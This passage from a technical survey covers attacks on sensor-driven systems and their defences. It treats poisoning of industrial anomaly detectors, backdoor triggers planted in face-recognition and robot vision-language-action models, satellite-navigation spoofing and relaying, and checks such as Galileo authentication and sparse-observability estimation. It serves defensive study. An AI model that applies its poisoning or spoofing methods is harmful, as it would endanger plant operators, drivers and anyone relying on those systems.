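Kravchik and his colleagues attacked a type of neural network called an autoencoder, which compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the error serves as a residual. Their detector raises an alarm when

$$\min_{k}\ \max_{j}\ \lvert \hat{y}_{kj} - y_{kj} \rvert > \tau$$

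where $y_{kj}$ is the reading of sensor $j$ at moment $k$, $\hat{y}_{kj}$ is its reconstruction and $\tau$ is the alarm limit. The worst residual has to stay above the limit for a whole stretch of time, so a brief spike does not count.

The attacker in this study controls one sensor and knows exactly how the detector works. He plans a particular attack, such as reporting a full tank as nearly empty, and checks whether a false signal part of the way there would raise an alarm. If it would, he tries a smaller step. Otherwise he sends the signal, waits for the detector to retrain, and repeats the process from there. He succeeds if the retrained detector raises no alarm on either the planned attack or normal data.

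The researchers tried this on recordings from the Singapore water plant, using seven attacks that falsify a tank's level, including the slow rise of 1 millimetre a second. They hid most of them. When the alarm limit was a fifth of the sensor's range, hiding each of the two slow attacks took only one or two poison samples. At half that limit, they could hide one of the two only if the detector looked at very short sequences of readings. The researchers had no access to the plant, so they simulated the attacks by altering recordings of normal operation.

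Earlier in 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai had stressed in *Can't Boil This Frog* how robust such detectors were. The later results only partly contradict that claim. In tests on artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data. The longer the attack takes, the more likely it is that an operator will notice it or that ordinary changes in the plant will undo it.

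Recordings also can't show how a working plant would react to false readings. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 20 controllers. Each of its four attacks falsified one sensor's readings to force a shutdown.

| Attack | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poison samples |
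|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to help. But the attacker had to work much harder than with recordings. The controllers responded to every false reading and disturbed other parts of the process. These disturbances could set off the detector or shut the plant down too early. The researchers ran many trial attacks in the simulator to train one model to predict the disturbances and another to predict shutdowns. A real attacker would need an accurate copy of the plant to do the same, much as Stuxnet's makers probably needed a working cascade.

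The attacker would also need to know the detector's design. Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a network with a different architecture, although it did reduce that network's residual. Keeping the design secret may therefore stop some attackers, but not one who has obtained it.

### Attacks on archived readings

Many plants train a detector once, on archived data, and an attacker or a careless engineer can contaminate the archive. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added readings from attacks on the Singapore plant to the data that 11 detectors used to learn normal behaviour. They scored each detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine.

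Adding randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1 per cent of the normal data cut the scores of four of the five best detectors from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.44. Four simpler detectors lost at most 0.07, even at 10 per cent, but they started lower, at 0.73–0.81, and missed more attacks when the data was clean. One of them, which looks for departures from the main patterns of variation, missed 31 per cent of attack readings, compared with 14 per cent for one of the four detectors whose scores fell sharply.

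The experiment probably exaggerates the damage for most of the detectors. For all but one, Ozbek and colleagues split the recordings at random between training and testing, so some of the injected readings in the training data came from only seconds before or after those in the test. Those detectors had in effect learned to accept near copies of the attacks they would later face. An attacker could arrange this by rehearsing the attack, but contamination from an unrelated incident might do less harm.

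### Models that wait for a chosen object

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor in a model that interprets images. The attacker adds training pictures that contain some object, the trigger, and gives them all the same false label. Training then minimises two kinds of error together:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ measures its error. The first sum covers $n$ clean pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. The second covers $m$ pictures $x'_j$ that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label $y_t$. Training can make both sums small, so the model performs normally in any test without the trigger. Unlike an adversarial patch, the trigger can be an ordinary object that the attacker chooses.

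Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested whether everyday objects work as backdoor triggers. They photographed 10 volunteers with and without items such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers, and used the 3,205 pictures to train face-recognition models. When 25 per cent of the training data was poisoned, six of the seven items made the models name the wrong person in more than 90 per cent of cases, apart from white tape on one of the three networks, where the rate was 81 per cent. Earrings worked less well because the models relied little on the edge of the face. Four defences failed, mainly because they depend on poisoned pictures producing unusual activity inside the network, and pictures with ordinary objects did not.

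An attacker would rarely control a quarter of the training data. More recent work on robots has needed much less. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, poisoned 4 per cent of the demonstrations used to train three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into robot movements. They compared a backdoor that only disrupts the task with one that makes the robot carry out a sequence of the attacker's choice. These are the averages in simulation:

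| Model | Task failed | Robot carried out the attacker's sequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 98% | 75% |
| SpatialVLA | 98% | 52% |
| π₀-fast | 99% | 48% |

The figures for failed tasks include any that the robot would have failed anyway. Controlling the robot was much less reliable than making it fail, especially in long tasks, where OpenVLA carried out the attacker's sequence only 19 per cent of the time. On a real robot arm running π₀-fast, the attacker's success rate was 50 per cent. One of the sequences was to drop a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish when the instruction was to put a cup on a plate. This backdoor needed both a blue cube in view and the word "magic" in the instruction, so an attacker who could only place objects in front of the camera could not have triggered it.

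Other triggers are harder to notice. *BadVLA* (2025) shows simulated arms that move smoothly until a common object such as a mug appears and then make detours and fail. *FlowHijack* (2026) proposes a potted plant in the background or a person wearing a watch as triggers. In *StepTrigger* (2026), the trigger is the state of a legged robot's contact with the ground, so searching the camera images for suspicious objects would not find it.

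### False reports to shared maps

When many devices contribute to one map, an attacker can mislead people without touching their devices. In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulled a handcart containing 99 phones along a street, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. The street turned from green to red on the map, which could send drivers another way, according to Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks*. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports that each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation, and that the jam appeared only while the cart kept moving. Weckert later confirmed to Android Authority that the project was real and said he had used 99 separate accounts.

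The evidence is his own video and account, which do not show how many drivers changed their route. The phones did not need to report anything false, because they really were moving slowly along that street and the map treated them as vehicles in a queue. Checking that each phone reported its true position would therefore not have exposed the trick.

An attacker can also distort the result more by using more devices. If a map averaged the speeds it received, adding one phone moving at 4 km/h to ten cars moving at 50 km/h would lower the average to 46 km/h, while adding 99 such phones would lower it to 8 km/h. Requiring a separate account or SIM card for each device makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

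The false ship positions around Hormuz in 2026 had a similar effect on a much larger scale, because other crews saw them on their charts. Both effects fade once accurate reports return, but they last longer if a system stores the false reports and learns from them, for instance to predict traffic or recognise suspicious ships. Robots that keep a memory of past experience have the same weakness even if nobody retrains them. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated unsafe behaviour as a danger of poisoning that memory.

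### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to freeze the baseline after installation. This stops an attacker from moving it, but the detector will gradually stop fitting the plant, and any poisoned data already in the archive will remain. A slow enough change in the readings may also escape a fixed baseline. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) added a steadily growing error to the velocity readings of four simulated robots and compared a model's prediction errors with those from a clean period. No detector responded when the error grew more slowly than a sharp threshold rate. A one-legged robot often fell before any alarm, although it also fell in about half the runs with almost no added error.

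Operators can let the baseline move more slowly instead. In the bearing example, halving $\lambda$ to 0.05 would force the attacker to sustain the attack for 67 days rather than 34. But after a genuine change, the baseline would take about two weeks rather than one to close half the gap. Pausing updates whenever the data seems to drift is unreliable. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of connected devices, found that few of a drift detector's alarms coincided with poisoning.

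Tighter alarm limits also slow the attacker. Kravchik and colleagues found that they could reduce the limit to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms on the Singapore recordings, though this might not work at a noisier plant. Making the detector examine longer sequences lowered its detection score by 2 to 4 per cent. On artificial signals, one attack needed 62 poisoned samples when a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector ran together, compared with 8 and 5 when each ran alone.

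Operators can test each retrained model against trusted reference data. The data has to include examples of attacks, because Kravchik's attacker deliberately keeps the detector accurate on normal readings, and the poisoned model would pass a test on those alone. In the bearing example, the operators would check that 100 °C still raises an alarm. They have to update the examples when the plant changes, and they can only include attacks they have thought of, so a backdoored robot would pass unless someone happened to test it with the trigger.

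Ozbek and colleagues call for controls on the integrity of training data. One such control is a provenance record, which lists where each reading came from and who has handled it since. The record could expose someone who altered the archive, but not a sensor that was already producing false readings, because it would correctly list that sensor as the source. Strict rules also mean discarding older data with an incomplete history, which leaves less data for training.

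Engineers can also set a limit that learning cannot change. An alarm at 80 °C, whatever the baseline, would stop the attack on the bearing, but someone would have to change the limit by hand if a new pump ran hotter. This works because the engineers know which temperatures are dangerous. They cannot set such a limit for a backdoored camera model because they don't know which harmless object will trigger the backdoor.

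## Can a sensor reading be authenticated?

Authenticating a sensor reading can mean verifying that it came from the right sender, that it arrived at the right time, or that it describes the real scene. A provenance record can show which sensor produced a reading, but the reading may still be false. Similarly, kidnappers might send a note in a hostage's handwriting and a photograph of him with a bruised face, holding today's newspaper. The handwriting shows who wrote the note and the newspaper shows that the photograph is recent, but neither shows that the bruises are real.

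Cryptography is best at verifying who sent a message. In a digital signature, the sender uses a private key to compute a number from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the number. Changing one bit of the message makes the check fail.

### How Galileo authenticates its messages

Galileo, the European satellite-navigation system, has authenticated its messages to civilian users since 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* describes the free service, which covers data such as each satellite's orbit and clock. The signal is too slow to carry a full digital signature with every message, so Galileo attaches short tags that it computes with a secret key. It publishes the key afterwards so that receivers can check the tags.

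1. Galileo's operators prepare a chain of keys with a one-way function $H$, so that $K_{j-1} = H(K_j)$. Anyone can compute an earlier key from a later one, but not the reverse. The satellites use the earliest key first.
2. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data $D_j$ and a tag. In a presentation on testing the service, Simon gives the tag as a shortened authentication code, roughly $\text{trunc}(\text{MAC}(K_j, D_j))$.
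3. The receiver stores both. Nobody outside the system knows $K_j$ yet, so an attacker cannot compute a valid tag for false data.
4. The satellite broadcasts $K_j$ 30 seconds later.
5. The receiver checks that $H(K_j)$ equals the previous key, which it already trusts. It then recomputes the tag from the stored data and accepts the data if the tags match.

The chain needs a trusted starting point, so the operators sign its first key with an ordinary digital signature. The receiver checks that signature with a public key, and checks the public key against a value installed during set-up. The receiver stores no secrets, so an attacker who takes one apart learns nothing that would help forge a message.

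Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make valid tags, so the receiver has to reject data that arrives after the key's release. This requires a clock accurate to within 30 to 300 seconds, depending on how the receiver uses the service. *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) points out that the scheme relies heavily on this clock, because it accepts any data, tag and key that match one another and pass the time check. An attacker who could set the clock back far enough could use a key that Galileo had already published to put valid tags on false data. Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, therefore specifies that the receiver must get its time from an external source.

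Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, is already in use on roads. *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (European GNSS Service Centre, 2026) reports that since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have a tachograph (a device that records driving) that supports OSNMA. Romania also requires Galileo-authenticated positions on new patrol vessels. The Service Centre acknowledges that OSNMA helps receivers recognise false data but does not prevent spoofing.

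### Relaying genuine signals

An attacker can delay messages without altering them. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway*, an account of a yearly test of jamming and spoofing, describes meaconing, in which an attacker captures real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them nearby. The authentication tags remain valid because Galileo generated them. Every receiver that locks onto the rebroadcast computes the position of the antenna that captured the signals instead of its own.

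An attacker who can separate the satellites' signals and delay each one by a different amount can choose the false position. The measured distance to satellite $i$ becomes

$$\rho'_i = \rho_i + c\,\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i \ge 0$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance the receiver would otherwise have measured, $c$ is the speed of light and $\delta_i$ is the added delay. The attacker cannot make a signal arrive early. But delaying all the others by a microsecond has the same effect on the computed position as making one arrive a microsecond early, because the receiver attributes any shared delay to its clock.

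Galileo's time check is far too loose to detect a rebroadcast signal. Even its strictest setting allows an error of 30 seconds, and the attacker needs delays of only microseconds. A more accurate clock would help. A signal rebroadcast from 30 kilometres away takes at least 100 microseconds to reach the receiver, but a quartz clock that drifts by one part in a million is off by that much after 100 seconds.

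The tags make it harder for an attacker to generate his own signal instead of rebroadcasting the real one, because he cannot predict them and has to read each new symbol off the air before copying it. Each symbol lasts 4 milliseconds, so he can guess at first and correct himself partway through. A receiver can look for wrong guesses at the start of each symbol. Fernandez-Hernandez (2026) says in *Beyond OSNMA* that the service makes replay harder only if the receiver verifies this unpredictability.

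A receiver with several antenna elements can also check which directions signals come from. Signals from real satellites arrive from across the sky, while those from a single rebroadcasting antenna all come from one place. Hansen and Skalski, two US transport officials, say in their presentation *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (2026) that civilian use of such antennas has become easier since the United States took the technology off its munitions list. Small drones will benefit less because, as Zeng, Lu and colleagues note in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (2026), limits on payload and computing power make large antenna arrays hard to use on them.

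### Authenticating the ranging code

The tags do not protect the spreading code, a rapid sequence of pluses and minuses that the receiver times to measure its distance from a satellite. This code is public in Galileo's open signals, so an attacker can combine authentic messages with false timing. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service addresses this by encrypting the code on the E6-C signal. Fernandez-Hernandez describes the procedure.

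1. Before a journey, the receiver downloads fragments of the secret code from a server. The operators have encrypted each fragment with a key derived from one that the satellites have yet to release.
2. During the journey, the receiver records a few tens of milliseconds of the signal, which it cannot yet interpret.
3. The satellites release the key, and the receiver decrypts the matching fragment.
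4. The receiver slides the fragment along its recording until the two match. The position of the match gives the signal's arrival time, and therefore the distance.

This works because the signal is weaker than the background noise. Each element of the code lasts about 0.2 microseconds, too short for an ordinary antenna to pick it out. A receiver that knows the sequence can add up thousands of elements, and over $N$ elements the signal grows by a factor of $N$ while the noise grows only by $\sqrt{N}$. A fragment of 8 milliseconds, one of the lengths in the tests, contains about 41,000 elements, so the ratio of signal to noise rises by a factor of about 200. An attacker who has to transmit before the key is released does not know the sequence and cannot add up the elements this way.

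An attacker can still defeat the scheme with a relay, rebroadcasting the waveform without knowing the code in it. Fernandez-Hernandez therefore calls the measured distance authentic "under some assumptions". The test receiver also checks for odd signal strengths, inconsistent measurements and traces of a second signal.

The planned service is also slow for a moving machine. It authenticates a position every 30 seconds, and a car at 60 km/h travels 500 metres in that time. The car would need its other sensors to guide it between authenticated positions, and could use those positions to correct the sensors.

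ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* reports that on 16 September 2026 five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to compute their positions. The Norwegian receivers were at Jammertest, where the authorities deliberately transmit false signals. The test is good evidence that the signal works outside a laboratory, but much weaker evidence that it is secure, because ESA gives no figures for how many attacks the receivers faced or rejected.

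Fernandez-Hernandez expected the service to begin in early 2027. ESA now says only that validation and accreditation will take place in 2027, before the service becomes operational. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) sets a target of encrypting the signal on all but three of the constellation's satellites in 2026. For the next generation of satellites, Caparra's *Galileo Second Generation Authentication Capabilities* (2026) lists ranging authentication for the ordinary open service as well.

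### The slower plans for GPS

GPS has no comparable service for civilians. Hansen and Skalski describe a two-part plan. The first part would authenticate both the data and the ranging code within the newer civilian signals. The second would use a separate channel to authenticate only the data, including that of the oldest civilian signal. This channel does not depend on new satellites, so it should be easier to introduce, but it would leave the ranging code unprotected.

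The more complete option depends on satellites and ground systems with a history of delay. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What the Space Force Is Eyeing for Its Future GPS Enterprise*, the Space Force cancelled its new GPS ground system in April 2026, when it was ten years late, and expects to start launching the next type of satellite in 2028. The U.S. Space Force's *2026 PICWG Meeting Minutes*, from the June meeting on public GPS signal specifications, record no proposal for authentication.

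The United States has an experimental design called Chimera, which replaces small parts of the public spreading code with secret markers that receivers can check later. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Navigation Technology Satellite* describes it as a way to authenticate a satellite's orbit data and its distance from the receiver together. An experimental satellite built to test Chimera went into orbit on 12 August 2025 for a one-year demonstration, according to GPS World's *AFRL launches NTS-3 Vanguard on ULA Vulcan rocket* (2025). Europe may authenticate American navigation data before the United States does, because the European GNSS Service Centre plans to have Galileo transmit authentication information for GPS messages as well as its own.

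### Signed images and the camera pointed at a screen

Some cameras now sign their pictures. The camera computes a short fingerprint of the image file and signs it with a private key stored inside the camera. In 2023, Leica sold the first such camera built to C2PA, an industry standard for recording an image's origin and edits. A car's camera could sign each frame the same way, which would stop an attacker with access to the cable between camera and computer from inserting false frames.

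A camera's signature on a picture can be trusted only if the signing key and the software that uses it are secure. In 2010 ElcomSoft, a Russian maker of password-recovery tools, extracted signing keys from Canon cameras and produced a validly signed picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sickle. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer used a camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign a picture that another camera had taken. Manufacturers can fix faults like these.

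A camera can validly sign a picture of a faked scene, and a better signature would not fix this. If someone displays a forged picture on a good screen and photographs it with a signing camera, the camera accurately records the light from the screen and signs the result. The signature correctly identifies the camera, and the time may be correct too. Similarly, researchers have projected a human figure onto the road in front of a Tesla. If the car's cameras had signed their frames, the frames showing the figure would still have had valid signatures.

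To detect photographs of screens, Sony records depth along with the picture. A screen is flat, so a street scene in which everything is one metre away is suspicious. An attacker would then have to build a solid model, which costs more than displaying a picture. The depth measurement exposes the screen, while the signature only stops someone from altering the depth data afterwards.

### Looking for replies to a secret pulse

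Unlike cameras, lidars and radars can secretly vary their pulses and reject any reply that does not match. Random timing is already common in lidars. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine lidar models and lists random timing for five of the six released between 2019 and 2021, but for none of the three older ones. Forged pulses can still match by luck, as the flooding attacks on fingerprinted lidars showed.

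Shoukry, Martin and colleagues proposed a more general check in *PyCRA* (2015). The sensor stops emitting at random moments but keeps measuring. A real echo stops as soon as the last of the emitted signal has returned. An attacker who does not know the sensor is silent keeps transmitting, which reveals the attack. Shoukry's team tested the check on magnetic sensors of the kind that measure wheel speed in anti-lock brakes.

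PyCRA works only if the attacker reacts too slowly, and a year later *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can react in time. If the sensor takes its next reading 100 microseconds after going silent, an attacker who samples the signal more often may notice the silence within 5 microseconds and stop transmitting. The sensor then detects nothing wrong. Shin and colleagues built the PyCRA check into a medical drop counter, which uses infrared light to measure how fast an infusion is running, and bypassed the check with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components.

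The sensor can sample faster in turn, which would also cost more, but this helps only up to a point. An attacker 10 metres away learns 33 nanoseconds late that the sensor has gone silent, and the last of his forged signal takes another 33 nanoseconds to arrive. But an echo from a real object 10 metres away would end after the same 67 nanoseconds. The timing therefore does not expose him if he reacts instantly or stands closer than the object he is imitating.

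### Secret test signals in control

A controller can test readings from sensors that emit no probing signal, such as thermometers, pressure gauges and level sensors, by varying its own commands slightly and checking that the readings respond. Mo and Sinopoli proposed this method in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), and later writers call it watermarking. A looped recording of old readings, like the one Stuxnet used, cannot reflect commands chosen after it was made.

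The controller sends $u_k = u_k^* + e_k$, where $u_k^*$ is the command it would normally choose and $e_k$ is a secret random number with mean zero. It predicts the next reading, including the effect of $e_k$, and computes the residual $z_k$. It raises an alarm when

$$g_k = \sum_{i=k-T+1}^{k} z_i^{\mathsf T} P^{-1} z_i > \eta$$

Here $P$ is the normal covariance of the residuals, $T$ is the number of readings in the test and $\eta$ is the alarm limit.

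Consider a water tank whose gauge is exact and whose controller corrects each deviation in full at the next step. Random disturbances $w$ move the level by about 1 centimetre per step, with a variance of 1. In honest operation the residual is just $w$. Without a test signal, a replay would leave a residual of the same size, $w'$, from the old disturbances in the recording, and the test would detect nothing. With a test signal, the replayed readings contain the effect of an old random number $e'$, while the prediction contains the new one:

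$$z = w' + e' - e$$

If the test signal has a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, the variance of the residual rises from 1 to 1.5 during a replay. With $T = 200$ and $\eta = 260$, the test would detect about 91 per cent of replays and raise a false alarm in about 0.3 per cent of tests without a replay.

The cost is worse control, because the random commands really do move the water. The standard deviation of the level rises from 1 to 1.12 centimetres. Doubling the test signal would give the same accuracy with only about 26 readings, but the standard deviation would rise to 1.41 centimetres. Mo and Sinopoli derive the general cost for a controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared effort:

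$$\Delta J = \operatorname{tr}\big[(R + B^{\mathsf T} S B)\,\Sigma\big]$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test signal, $R$ is the penalty on effort, $B$ describes how commands move the process, and $S$ measures how much a deviation now will cost later. The cost is proportional to the variance of the test signal, so an operator has to choose between tight control and fast detection.

An attacker who can read the commands and has a good model of the process can defeat this check by calculating the right response and adding it to the false readings. Stuxnet ran inside the controller, so it could have read a test signal that the same controller generated. Operators would need to generate the signal and run the check on equipment separate from the controller.

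The other weakness is that a test signal shows only that a reading responds to the process, not that it is accurate. An attacker can therefore pass on the live readings with an error added. If a gauge reads half a metre low, its readings still rise and fall with every random command. The residual jumps once, when the error begins, and an attacker can avoid even that by introducing the error slowly. The researchers who took water from the Gignac canal altered live readings in this way, so a test signal would probably not have exposed them.

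### Distance bounding

Brands and Chaum introduced distance bounding in 1993 to show that a device is nearby. A verifier sends the device a random bit, and the device replies at once with a bit that depends on both the challenge and a secret. If the reply arrives after time $t$, and the device needs time $t_p$ to produce it, the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \le \frac{c\,(t - t_p)}{2}$$

An attacker can make the device seem further away by delaying the reply, but because no signal travels faster than light, he can make it seem closer only by guessing the reply. He has a one in two chance of guessing each bit correctly, and about a one in a million chance of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds.

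In 2011 Francillon, Danev and Čapkun relayed the radio signals between keyless cars and their keys, and opened and started all ten models they tested. The keys gave genuine replies to fresh challenges, so the cryptography worked. With a key 50 metres away, the relay adds at least 333 nanoseconds to the round trip, which a car could detect if it timed the reply precisely.

The processing time $t_p$ has to be very short, because an attacker can exploit any slack in it. Aircraft measure their distance from ground beacons that typically wait 50 microseconds before replying. The reply contains no secret, so an attacker next to the beacon could answer immediately and make the beacon seem 7.5 kilometres closer. Slow radio symbols cause a similar problem, because an attacker can start sending a reply before knowing what it should be. In *Ghost Peak* (2022), Leu and colleagues exploited the way receivers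 detect very short radio pulses to make commercial ranging chips, including one in iPhones, report a distance of 0 metres instead of 12 in up to 4 per cent of attempts.

Distance bounding needs a device that replies to the verifier and shares a secret or a trusted key with it. A pedestrian has no such device, and navigation satellites do not reply to receivers, which is why relay attacks work against satellite navigation. The principle still helps a lidar with unpredictable pulses, because the matching echoes an attacker can deliberately forge will always appear to come from farther away than his own equipment. A car can also favour the earliest matching echo, so that a later forgery does not replace a real obstacle. However, rain and dust also return early echoes, so such a car would sometimes brake when there is no obstacle.

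### Which claims the checks secure

The table assumes that the attacker has not stolen a key or taken control of the equipment that runs the check.

| Method | Right sender | Right time | Real scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo message authentication | Yes, for navigation data | Only to within 30–300 seconds | No |
| Ranging-code authentication | Yes, for the ranging signal | Stops forgery in advance, but not relaying | No |
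| Signed image | Yes, for the camera | Only if the camera's clock is reliable | No |
| Secret pulses or silences | Partly: the reply matches this sensor's pulses | Yes, if the sensor is faster than the attacker | No, a later forged echo can pass |
| Secret test signal | No | Yes, if the attacker cannot read the commands | Partly: the readings respond, but may be offset |
| Distance bounding | Yes, for a device with a key | Yes, to within nanoseconds | Partly: the device is no further away than measured |

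Signatures are best at authenticating the sender of a reading, because a private key can identify a device but not a physical condition such as a wet road or an overfull tank. Some checks do test the scene, by sending out a signal or changing the physical process, but each tests only one property. To confirm that the water in a tank is really at 2 metres, a defender still needs another measurement of it.

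## How many honest sensors does a system need?

A sensor counts as honest here if nobody has falsified its readings. Suppose the operators of the water tank fit a second gauge. If one gauge reads 2 metres and the other 1.5, the operators know that something is wrong, but not which gauge to believe. A third gauge lets them identify the false reading as long as an attacker has falsified only one of the three, because the two honest gauges will agree.

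Suppose an attacker may have falsified up to $s$ of $p$ identical, perfectly accurate sensors. The defender can detect the attack if $p \ge s+1$, because at least one honest sensor will disagree with the false ones. Recovering the true value requires $p \ge 2s+1$, so that honest sensors form a majority. With only $2s$ sensors, the attacker can make half of them agree on a false value, and the defender can't tell from the readings which half is honest.

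How the defender combines the readings also matters. If two gauges read 2 metres and a falsified one reads 20, the average is 8 metres, and a larger false reading would raise it further. The median, or middle reading, is still 2. As long as most sensors are honest, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest readings.

Few machines carry many copies of the same sensor, though. A plant measures pressure in one place and flow in another. The defender can't compare the two by voting and needs a model of how they are related.

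### Sensors that measure different things

The usual model for this problem, without noise, is

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + a(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ lists the unknown quantities at step $t$, and the matrix $A$ describes how they change from one step to the next. Each row of $C$ describes what one sensor measures, and $y(t)$ lists the readings. The attacker adds the vector $a(t)$, whose entries are zero for honest sensors and can take any value for the others. Commands from the controller would add a known term, which the defender can subtract.

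The state is observable if the defender can compute it from honest readings over a few steps. For example, the state of a train moving at a steady speed is its position and speed. One position sensor is enough to compute both, because two successive positions give the speed. The defender can't compute the position from a speedometer alone, however long it runs, because trains in different places can move at the same speed.

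Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove that a defender can always recover the state from readings with up to $s$ falsified sensors if and only if the state stays observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed. They call this property $2s$-sparse observability. An equivalent requirement, from Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, is that any two different states must produce different readings on more than $2s$ sensors.

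To see why the condition is necessary, suppose it fails. Then we can remove $2s$ sensors and find two different states, $x$ and $x'$, that give identical readings on the rest. Split the removed sensors into two groups of $s$. When the true state is $x$, the attacker makes the first group report what it would report under $x'$ and leaves the second group alone. The readings are then consistent with $x$ if the first group was falsified and with $x'$ if the second was, so no software can tell which state is the true one.

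The condition is also sufficient. If a set of readings fit two different states, each with at most $s$ falsified sensors, then at most $2s$ sensors would be falsified in one case or the other. The remaining sensors would fit both states, so the state would not be observable from them alone. The condition rules this out, so only one state can fit the readings.

So no system can recover its state from every attack on half or more of its sensors, because removing $2s$ of them would leave none. For many systems, the limit is lower. Suppose the train has three position sensors and two speedometers. It can withstand one falsified sensor but not two, because removing four of the five might leave only a speedometer, which can't determine position. If an attacker shifts the readings of two position sensors forward by a kilometre, the readings also fit a train one kilometre further on with one faulty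 position sensor. The speedometers give the same reading in both places, so adding ten more wouldn't help.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker keeps to the same sensors throughout. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) considers this realistic when reaching a new sensor is slow compared with the process. The assumption suits an attacker who has to rewire gauges one at a time much better than one inside the plant's network, who may be able to alter a different reading at every step. After ten steps, ten sensors could each have reported something false.

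Attackers can also combine false readings with false commands, as they did at Natanz. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues show that if up to $r$ commands may also be false, the remaining sensors must determine the state even when the defender does not know $2r$ of the commands, whichever $2r$ those are. This condition is harder for the same sensors to meet, because the defender can no longer predict how the process should have moved.

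### Detecting a false reading without finding it

Detecting falsified sensor readings takes about half as much redundancy as correcting them. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, explain this by comparison with error-correcting codes. Let $\theta$ be the largest number such that the defender can remove any $\theta$ sensors and still compute the state from the rest. Any two different states then give different readings on at least $\theta+1$ sensors, so the defender can detect an attack that falsifies up to $\theta$ sensors, but can correct the readings only if fewer than $(\theta+1)/2$ are falsified.

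Suppose pipes A and B carry 3 and 5 litres a second. One sensor measures the flow in A, another the flow in B, and a third the total. The honest readings are 3, 5 and 8. If an attacker changes the total to 9, the readings contradict one another, but any of the three sensors could be at fault. Pipe A might carry 4, pipe B might carry 6, or the total might be wrong.

Now add a sensor that measures the difference, A minus B, which is −2. Any two of the four sensors are enough to compute both flows, so $\theta = 2$. With the sum falsified, the readings are 3, 5, 9 and −2. Taking the sensors two at a time gives four possible pairs of flows:

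| Flows in A and B | Readings they predict | Sensors that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3, 5, 8, −2 | sum |
| 4 and 5 | 4, 5, 9, −1 | A, difference |
| 3 and 6 | 3, 6, 9, −3 | B, difference |
| 3.5 and 5.5 | 3.5, 5.5, 9, −2 | A, B |

Only the true flows can explain the readings with a single false sensor. A defender who knows that at most one sensor is false can therefore reject the reported sum and use the correct flows.

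Suppose instead that the attacker falsifies two sensors together, raising pipe A's reading to 4 and the sum to 9. The readings are now 4, 5, 9 and −2. Flows of 4 and 5 match every reading except the difference, while the true flows of 3 and 5 conflict with two readings. A defender who picks the flows that imply the fewest false sensors will accept the false flows and reject the honest difference sensor. The same attack would have been harmless to a defender who stopped at any contradiction.

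A designer with four sensors has to decide whether the system should shut down when the readings disagree or correct them and keep running. If it shuts down, it is safe against two falsified sensors, but anyone who falsifies one can stop it at will. If it corrects the readings, one falsified sensor can't stop it, but two can mislead it. Shutting down is sensible for a chemical plant that can stop safely. An aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs to correct the readings, which requires a larger number of honest sensors.

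### False readings that leave no trace

An attacker who also changes the difference sensor to −1 produces readings of 4, 5, 9 and −1. These match flows of 4 and 5 exactly, so no check on these four readings can detect the attack. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) describes the general form of this attack for the software that estimates a power grid's condition.

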